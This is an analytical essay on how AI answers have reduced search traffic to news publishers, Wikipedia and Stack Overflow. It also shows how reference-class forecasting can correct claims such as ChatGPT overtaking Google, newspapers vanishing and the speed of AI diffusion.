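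The effect on total readership is much smaller. In Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026), page views from Google Search fell 34% between December 2024 and December 2025, but average weekly page views from all sources fell only 6% from 2024 to 2025, from 7.64 billion to 7.19 billion. These figures are compatible, because a site that gets a fifth of its page views from search and loses a third of those loses about 7% of its total. Chartbeat called the 6% fall normal after a year full of elections. It sells software to publishers, which gives it some reason to reassure them, though it also published the figures that alarmed them.

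Chatbots have not replaced the traffic that publishers lost. Page views from ChatGPT more than tripled in a year, but chatbots still accounted for less than 1% of all page views, according to Chartbeat. The *Digital News Report 2025*, from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, found that only 7% of people across 48 countries used chatbots for news each week, though the share was 15% among those under 25. Both shares are probably higher now that ChatGPT has many more users.

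Total Google traffic can hide the fall in traffic from search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Traffic From Google To Publishers Stable Over Years* reported Chartbeat data in 2025 that showed steady traffic. But much of that traffic now comes from Discover, a feed of articles that Google picks for people who haven't searched for anything. PPC Land's *Small publishers lost 60% of search traffic as AI reshapes the web* (2026) reports that web search's share of referrals to news publishers fell from 51% in 2023 to 27% in late 2025, while Discover's share rose. Publishers can't rely on Discover either, because page views from it fell 16% in 2025.

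A falling share of page views can exaggerate publishers' loss of search traffic. Search engines supplied 12% of North American publishers' page views in the third quarter of 2026, but Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, cautions that a lower share doesn't by itself show that search sent fewer readers. Traffic from other sources may have grown instead.

Visits to the top American news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, according to estimates from the measurement firm Similarweb in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). There was a presidential election in November 2024, though, so part of the fall is a return to normal. The fall in visitors to the largest newspapers' sites before ChatGPT appeared was also measured from an election season.

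There is little evidence about the effect on publishers' finances. Reach, Britain's largest commercial news publisher, reported in July 2026 that its Google referrals had fallen 55% in a year, and it halved its interim dividend. Piano's *The great traffic reckoning* reports that, on average across hundreds of publishers' sites, search traffic fell 36%, audience 9% and revenue 16%. Piano sells software for building subscriptions, so it has a commercial interest in its recommendation that publishers find direct readers. Still, revenue fell by more than audience, which fits an argument in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links* (VandeHei, 2026). In it, Axios' chief executive argues that people who arrive from search have a specific need and tend to be worth more than passers-by from social media.

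### Readers who were leaving anyway

Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search strategy at The Telegraph, argues in Search Engine Journal's *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* that AI is not the root of publishers' trouble. He looked at direct visits, in which people type a site's address or use a bookmark. AI Overviews can't intercept these visits because the reader never sees a results page. In Similarweb data for 15 publishers, direct traffic fell 33.1% in three years at popular titles, 23.4% at premium ones and 19.9% at public service publishers. It fell about a third faster among people under 35.

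Searches for the titles by name also fell, by 25 to 56%. He dates the start of that decline to the Daily Mail's peak in 2013, long before chatbots could have caused it.

This is good evidence that publishers have a second problem in addition to the first. Some of the lost direct visitors may have moved to the publishers' apps, as Clarkson-Bennett concedes. AI could also slowly reduce direct traffic, since people who never come across a site don't get into the habit of visiting it. However, *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* (Southern, 2026) reports that direct traffic to Chartbeat's customers grew in the latest year while Google referrals fell. The two samples differ in country and period, so both could be right.

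Social media has also been sending publishers fewer readers. Facebook referrals have fallen 50% since 2019, and the share of traffic going directly to home pages and landing pages has dropped to 11.5% from a pandemic high of 16.3%, according to Search Engine Land's *Google traffic to news publishers is steady, but it isn’t traditional Search*. The fall in search referrals stands out because it is recent and steep, and the experiment explains at least part of it. Nobody has a comparable experiment for total readership, and a publisher who blames AI for its whole decline in readership is probably wrong.

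The Daily Mail shows how a large loss per search can be a small loss overall. When an AI Overview appears, the paper's click-through rate is 56.1% lower on desktop and 48.2% lower on mobile. But Carly Steven, who led its search work, told Press Gazette (*AI referral traffic not making up for search losses*) that the effect on breaking news may be negligible, because readers have often moved on to another story by the time Google produces a summary. Over half the paper's traffic is direct, and more than 60% of its Google search traffic comes from people who typed its name. Sites that publish recipes or medical explanations have neither breaking news nor a large audience that looks for them by name.

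### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

Reference sites are more like the recipe site than the Daily Mail, since most people come to them with a question. Wikipedia carries no advertising, so it loses no revenue directly when it loses a visit. But fewer visits could leave it with fewer volunteers and donors, most of whom were readers first.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reported in October 2025 that human page views were roughly 8% lower over a few months of 2025 than in the same months of 2024. It had first corrected its count for bots disguised as people, which had inflated the spring 2025 figures. The Foundation attributed the fall to AI and social media changing how people look for information. Because the 8% covers views from every source, it should be compared with the 6% fall in publishers' total page views rather than their 34% loss of traffic from Google.

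*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024), an earlier study by Neal Reeves, Wenjie Yin and Elena Simperl, compared twelve language editions of Wikipedia before and after ChatGPT's release and found no fall in readers or editors. Page views rose, but by less in languages whose speakers could use ChatGPT than in the others. This suggests that ChatGPT may have slowed Wikipedia's growth.

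*The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (2013), by Aaron Halfaker and colleagues, traces the decline in active editors on English Wikipedia to 2007, fifteen years before ChatGPT appeared. It attributes the decline to rules and automated tools that drove away well-meaning newcomers. The Wikimedia Foundation's warning that fewer visits may mean fewer volunteers is reasonable, but it is a forecast, and any test of it will have to account for this earlier decline.

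Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, has suffered far more. Programmers posted over 200,000 new questions a month at its peak in 2014. The news site DevClass reported that they posted fewer than 4,000 in December 2025, 78% fewer than a year earlier. When Stack Overflow loses readers, it usually loses contributors too, because a programmer who gets an answer from an assistant doesn't post the question, and nobody writes the public answer that later readers would have found.

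Questions on Stack Overflow had been declining for years before ChatGPT, so the raw drop overstates AI's share. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) tries to isolate ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, whose questions it then answered badly. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen about 25% relative to the others. Posts fell among experienced and inexperienced users alike, and the average quality of the remaining posts changed little, so ChatGPT was not just replacing beginners' duplicate questions.

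The 25% is probably a minimum, since some Russian and Chinese programmers got around the restrictions. It also covers only the first six months, when the assistants were much weaker at programming. No similar comparison covers the years since, but the earlier gradual decline can't easily explain a 78% fall in one year, and neither can anything else except AI.

Not all volunteer sites have lost traffic. Clarkson-Bennett found that search traffic to Reddit, a network of discussion forums, rose 114% over the three years in which newspapers were losing readers. People often go to Reddit for other people's opinions and experiences, and a summary replaces those less well than it replaces a line of working code. Google has also ranked Reddit higher, so this growth reflects Google's choices as much as what readers want.

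### What publishers expected to lose

The Reuters Institute asks news executives each winter what they expect. In its 2025 trends report, 74% were worried about losing search traffic that year. They didn't predict how much they would lose, so nobody can calculate how far off they were. By November 2025, Google Search referrals to more than 2,500 news sites had fallen 33% in a year.

The 280 executives in the 2026 edition, from 51 countries, expected referrals from search engines to fall 43% over the next three years, or about 17% a year, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. Referrals had just fallen at twice that rate, so the executives were expecting the decline to slow.

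The decline in search referrals has sped up so far. The executives' forecast runs to about the end of 2028, so a final score is two years away, and Chartbeat's 40% fall includes some months before they made the forecast. If referrals fall 40% during 2026 and then stop falling, publishers will keep 60% of their search traffic, against the 57% forecast, for a signed log error of −0.05. If referrals fall 40% in each of the three years, publishers will keep 22%, and the error will be +0.97, meaning that the forecast was more than two and a half times the traffic they kept. The forecast will be accurate only if the decline stops almost at once or slows a great deal.

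The Association of Online Publishers made a gloomier forecast with a cruder method. It studied 10.8 billion page views at eight large British publishing groups and found that Google referrals fell 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. Richard Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, extended that rate and concluded that page views from Google would halve by the third quarter of 2027. The arithmetic is right, since ten quarterly falls of 7.1% leave 48% of the original traffic. But one quarterly change is a weak basis for a two-year projection. News traffic varies with the season and events, and a quarter with an election could have shown a rise.

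The projection implies that traffic falls about 25% a year. Chartbeat's publishers lost 40% in the year to July 2026, and Reach lost 55%. The forecast for the traffic remaining after the first year was therefore 24% too high compared with Chartbeat's figure (a log error of +0.22) and 66% too high compared with Reach's (+0.50), though neither figure covers the same group of publishers that the association studied. Reeves published the projection in July 2026, when another year of data was already available, so the association could have checked the first four quarters before projecting the next five.

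## Turning the record into a corrected AI forecast

The British publishers projected that page views from Google would halve but gave no range. A reader can improve on such a forecast by checking how similar ones turned out, a method called *reference class forecasting*. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the idea in the 1970s, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later turned it into a routine for estimating the cost of railways and roads.

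### The outside view

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, separate what a forecaster knows about the case at hand from what she knows about how similar cases ended. In a forecast of a new novel's sales, the first kind of knowledge includes the plot and the author, and the second includes how well novels usually sell. They found that people rely mainly on the first kind, even when they have little of it.

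Kahneman had seen this himself. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells how a team writing a school curriculum in Israel estimated that it needed another 18 to 30 months. When asked how comparable teams had done, the team's curriculum expert recalled that about 40% had given up and none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and finished eight years later, but schools rarely used the curriculum.

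Kahneman and Tversky propose two corrections, the first for guesses that are too extreme. Suppose an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books of its type average 4,000, and he can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough measure of how well he predicts. He should therefore keep 60% of the distance between his guess and the average, which gives a forecast of 8,800 copies. An editor who could pick no better than chance should forecast 4,000 for every book.

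The second correction widens ranges that are too narrow. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, the correct answer typically fell outside people's 98% ranges more than 25% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky advise starting from the range of outcomes in the whole class and multiplying its width by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. With a ρ of 0.4, the range for one book is still 92% as wide as the range for all books of its type, so moderate skill at prediction narrows the range only slightly.

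The rail forecasts Flyvbjerg studied needed a third kind of correction because they were all too optimistic. On average, passenger numbers were 51.4% below forecast and costs were 44.7% above, and cost forecasts did not improve over seventy years of data. Correcting for the average error would lower a forecast of 10,000 riders to about 4,900. Britain's transport department and Treasury adopted this kind of adjustment for large transport projects in 2004.

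Forecasts of online shopping were not consistently too high or too low, so they support the editor's correction better than the planner's. In the eight Forrester growth forecasts compared earlier, each extra ten percentage points of forecast growth went with only about four extra points of actual growth. The forecast made in 2000 accounts for much of this relationship, but the figure without it is about three points. Forrester's high growth forecasts needed lowering, even though its forecasts were about right on average.

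Kahneman and Tversky called their procedure a set of suggestions that nobody had systematically evaluated. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology. Kahneman and Tversky address the second problem by comparing the percentage by which each project overran, since the costs of developing two different technologies may have nothing in common. The signed log error also allows comparison across different units, so the ratio of forecast to outcome might carry over from dollars of online shopping to ChatGPT queries.

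### Five steps

1. Restate the claim as one quantity, with a population, a date and a named source for the outcome. If the claim mixes use, substitution and income, split it.
2. Choose the reference class before looking at its errors. Write down why each case belongs, and count the independent episodes, which will be fewer than the forecasts.
3. Shift the estimate by the class's average signed log error, b, by multiplying it by e^(−b). Do this only if b is at least twice its standard error, which is the spread of the errors, s, divided by the square root of the number of independent episodes.
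4. Widen the interval. Dividing and multiplying the estimate by e^(1.3s) gives a range that should contain about 80% of outcomes.
5. List the observations that would change the forecast, with thresholds, before any of them arrive.

Suppose a forecast is 100 and the errors in its class average +0.4 with a spread of 0.5. The shift lowers the estimate to 67, and the widening gives a range from 35 to 128. The original forecast is still inside this range, so the procedure does not show that the forecaster was wrong.

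At the end of step 4, most people want to explain why their own case is special. *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) allows adjustments for a project that is more or less risky than others in its class, but warns that adjusting without objective evidence may reintroduce optimism.

### When would ChatGPT match Google?

*Google AI Overviews Clear 60%*, from the marketing agency Xponent21, promotes a projection that ChatGPT will pass Google's search volume by 2027. A checkable version would compare the number of ChatGPT questions that trigger a web search worldwide each month with the number of queries typed into Google. In November 2026, OpenAI estimated that the first number was one-fifth of the second.

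If both totals keep growing at steady rates, the time to parity depends only on the difference between those rates:

years to parity = ln 5 ÷ (ChatGPT's yearly growth rate − Google's yearly growth rate)

The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61. If the difference is 0.7, the ratio doubles every year and reaches parity in 2.3 years, in early 2029. If the difference is 0.35, parity takes 4.6 years, arriving in mid-2031.

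Both rates have some support. ChatGPT's weekly users quadrupled in 21 months, a growth rate of 0.79 a year. Google hasn't published its query growth, but if it is about 10% a year, the difference is roughly 0.7. The lower rate fits a comparison of query counts. Stox, in *ChatGPT Has 12% of Google's Search Volume*, estimated that in mid-2025 ChatGPT received 18% as many prompts as Google did searches, and that 65% of ChatGPT's use counted as search, which gives about 12%. Going from 12% to 20% in 16 months implies a difference of 0.38. Visits to all AI platforms give a similar difference. They grew 70% in a year, according to Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*, which is a rate of 0.53, or about 0.43 after subtracting the same guess for Google.

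The query counts aren't strictly comparable, though, because Stox included questions that ChatGPT answered from memory and OpenAI's figure leaves those out. In data from the search-analytics firm Semrush, reported by MediaPost, the share of ChatGPT sessions with search switched on varied between 15% and 66.3%. If a third of prompts triggered a search in mid-2025, the comparable starting point was 6% and the difference in growth rates was 0.9. OpenAI can also raise the ratio by making ChatGPT search more often, even if people ask no more questions.

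The starting ratio is also uncertain. Southern (2026) notes in *Google's Search Volume Is About 5x ChatGPT's, OpenAI Says* that traffic data suggest a different one. If ChatGPT's search volume is actually a tenth of Google's, parity takes one more year at the faster rate and two more at the slower.

A steady rate is also a generous assumption. If the difference starts at 0.7 but halves every year, the ratio levels off at about 55% and never reaches parity. If the difference shrinks by a third every year, parity takes 6.6 years. Six months from now, it would be hard to tell a steady rate from one that halves yearly, since the ratio would be 28% in one case and 27% in the other.

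The reference class is the thirteen online retail forecasts scored earlier. Their errors average +0.04, so they give no reason to shift the AI forecast. Dividing each error by the forecast's horizon in years shows how far off the forecast growth rate was, apart from differences in what each forecaster counted. The spread of those yearly errors is 0.21, and the table applies this spread to both growth rates.

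| Difference in yearly growth | Years to parity | Two-thirds range | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 to 3.3 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| 0.35 | 4.6 | 2.9 to 11.5 | 2.3 to more than 300 |

The slower case has, in effect, no latest date, because an error of ordinary size for online retail forecasts would eliminate the difference between the two growth rates. Even this range understates the uncertainty, because the thirteen forecasts come from about three separate episodes. If each episode counts once, the 90% range for the *faster* case runs from about one year to never.

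Parity by the end of 2027 would need a difference of about 1.4, which would quadruple the ratio in a year. That is outside every range in the table, though inside the wider range for the faster case if the record counts as three episodes. So parity before 2028 looks unlikely, and naming a particular later year would be a guess.

Parity would not show that Google had shrunk, either. Graphite's *Five Percent* argues that such projections wrongly assume a fixed number of searches, when the total is growing. It also classifies 48% of prompts as something other than search, because users are asking ChatGPT to do or express something.

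Several observations would change this forecast. One is the number of Google searches per American user, which the search analyst Rand Fishkin calls "the canary in the coalmine". It rose from 95.3 in December 2025 to 102.5 in March 2026, according to PPC Land. A year of decline would favour the faster case. Another is the share of ChatGPT users who also use Google, which Similarweb put at 95% in both September 2025 and May 2026.

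Forecasters should be more patient with reports of a stall. In early 2026 Search Engine Land reported that ChatGPT's growth had plateaued. By November, OpenAI's Adam Fry was saying that it had grown from 1 billion to 1.2 billion users in two months, as Schwartz reports. Competition may matter more. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's share of AI app use fell from 69.1% to 45.3% in a year, with Google's Gemini among the gainers. AI assistants as a group could pass conventional search even if ChatGPT never does, and Google would be partly responsible.

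### A claim that newspapers will vanish

Claims that an institution will die need separate estimates for usage, income and survival, because a forecaster can be right about one and wrong about another. Seer Interactive's *Everybody Calm Down. ChatGPT Didn't Kill Google* (2023) argued that Google would survive. In a June 2026 update, its writer concluded that he had been right about that but had underestimated how fast search itself would change.

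Someone might claim that AI answers will put most American newspapers out of business by the end of 2031. The last great shock to newspapers had very different effects on their revenue, jobs and number of titles.

| American newspapers | Change |
|---|---|
| Advertising revenue, 2005 to 2022 | −80% |
| People employed, 2005 to 2025 | −75% |
| Number of newspapers, 2005 to 2025 | −39% |

Search supplies only about an eighth of North American publishers' page views, so even if AI answers eliminated all search visits, the direct loss would be no more than that. Publishers are also losing habitual readers, and a forecaster would have to estimate that loss separately.

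Newspaper income is likely to fall further. Advertising revenue shrank about 9% a year between 2018 and 2022. If that decline continued until 2031 and reader revenue held steady at $11.6 billion, total income would be about $15.8 billion, a quarter below its 2022 level. Reader revenue depends heavily on a few national titles with millions of digital subscribers, so the typical local paper would do worse.

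Newspaper survival has the best base rate. Medill's latest figures imply that about 4,300 newspapers are left and that nearly three close every week. At that pace, roughly 3,500 would remain at the end of 2031. At twice that pace, about 2,700 would remain. More than eight would have to close every week from now on for most of them to be gone by then.

The claim therefore looks wrong about survival, though the same five years could be miserable for the papers' owners and staff. Past errors give no sensible basis for shifting the forecast. Ballmer, Drucker and Christensen all predicted too many deaths, but a reference class made of famous misses would make any new warning look foolish. More than six closures a week for a year, or a fall in reader revenue, would be a good reason to revise the forecast.

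### Is the internet the right comparison?

Both cases assume that the internet's record is relevant to AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think it is. Their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" groups AI with electricity and the internet as technologies whose large effects arrive slowly. In their account, better models speed up only the first part of a process in which a new capability must become a product, people must learn to use it, and organisations must then change their rules and routines around it.

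In a follow-up in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they complain that commentators confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can release a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people may not use it. Their best example is ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They accept that instant deployment removes one delay that slowed the internet, but they expect this to speed diffusion only slightly.

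The strongest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also published AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor study the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying approved software, when the boldest users set the pace of adoption. People also don't need an institution's permission to use AI. A doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot between patients without installing anything or attending a training day.

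The two sides also cite very different figures for doctors. The AI Futures writers cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used AI for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. "Clinical decisions" is a much looser category than "a second opinion on a diagnosis", and the samples may differ, so the doctors in both surveys could be using AI in the same way.

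The deeper disagreement is over who does the work of adopting. A company that went online in 1998 had to hire people, rewrite procedures and train staff. An AI agent could do much of that itself, and the AI Futures writers expect AI systems first to speed up AI research inside the laboratories and then to help clear away outside obstacles such as red tape. If so, the old delays are a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that regulation, legal liability and office politics lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They give the example of American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. The financial firm Citadel Securities argued similarly in February 2026 that a technology able to improve itself does not produce adoption that speeds itself up (quoted in Offsetting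 Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement*, 2026).

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of organisations. If the share of American work hours in which people use generative AI keeps growing at its rate since 2024, it will take more than eight years to reach half. Meanwhile, AI models more than doubled their score on FrontierMath in about nine months. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26, finds that 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions.

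The firms in that survey also forecast that adoption would rise from 18% to 22% within six months. The Census figure was about a quarter by December 2026, so if adoption rose steadily, it was between 21% and 22% at midyear, very close to their forecast. Asking companies therefore seems a reasonable way to predict how fast they will adopt AI, at least over the next six months.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the slow-diffusion argument for jobs but not for dangers. As Kapoor and Narayanan summarise Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, he points to unemployment below 5% and ordinary economic growth, yet thinks AI's unpredictable new abilities set it apart from earlier technologies. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its routines.

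The other side's strongest evidence comes from the heaviest users and the most capable systems. The gap between OpenAI's heaviest business customers and its typical ones more than tripled in the first half of 2026, as one would expect if the boldest users are pulling away. Agents have also become much more independent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with three colleagues in May 2026 that evidence was mounting that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no human help. Kapoor and Narayanan had conceded in 2025 that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems repeatedly build better AI systems.

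They added that if they are wrong, they will probably be wholesale wrong. A forecast may therefore need separate paths as well as a wider range. Business adoption is growing by about seven percentage points a year, which would take it to 46% by the end of 2029. Suppose a forecaster gives that path an 80% chance and gives a 20% chance to a path where AI agents do the adopting, on which she expects 85%. Her average is 54%, which she doesn't expect on either path. She would do better to report both paths with their probabilities and name an observation that would distinguish them, such as a year in which the share of work hours done with AI doubles.

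The internet is therefore a reasonable reference class for forecasting how deeply organisations will use AI over the next few years. It is a poor one for how quickly individuals will try an AI assistant, because they have already taken up AI faster than they took up the internet. The internet's pace gives only a lower limit there. The internet offers no comparable cases for what AI will do inside the laboratories that build it.

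### When to leave a forecast alone

The right shift is often zero. The online retail errors average +0.04 with a spread of 0.73, and with three independent episodes the standard error of that average is 0.42, ten times the average. With errors this scattered, it would take about 24 independent episodes to establish that forecasters were typically even 35% too high, far more than any branch of internet forecasting has.

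Correcting a new forecast for the average error of past forecasts can make it much worse. Late in 2000, a reader could have looked up the four forecasts made in 1995 and 1997, found that they were too low by an average of 0.79 in log terms, and raised Forrester's new forecast for 2005 by the same amount. The forecast would have gone from $269 billion to about $590 billion, while actual sales were $88.8 billion.

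Most of the recent errors in AI forecasts were underestimates, but they come from a single surge and are weak evidence about adoption. Raising every AI forecast because of them would repeat the same mistake. Someone forecasting library visits has even less to go on, because no set of similar past forecasts has been checked against outcomes. They should say so and use the recent trend in visits.

The case for widening ranges rests on decades of experiments in which people's ranges were too narrow, whatever they were estimating, so it doesn't depend on these small samples. Kahneman and Tversky warn that sparse data make the far ends of a range unreliable. A forecaster with three episodes therefore shouldn't quote a 98% interval to the nearest percentage point, but she can still give a rough range such as "somewhere between two years and never".
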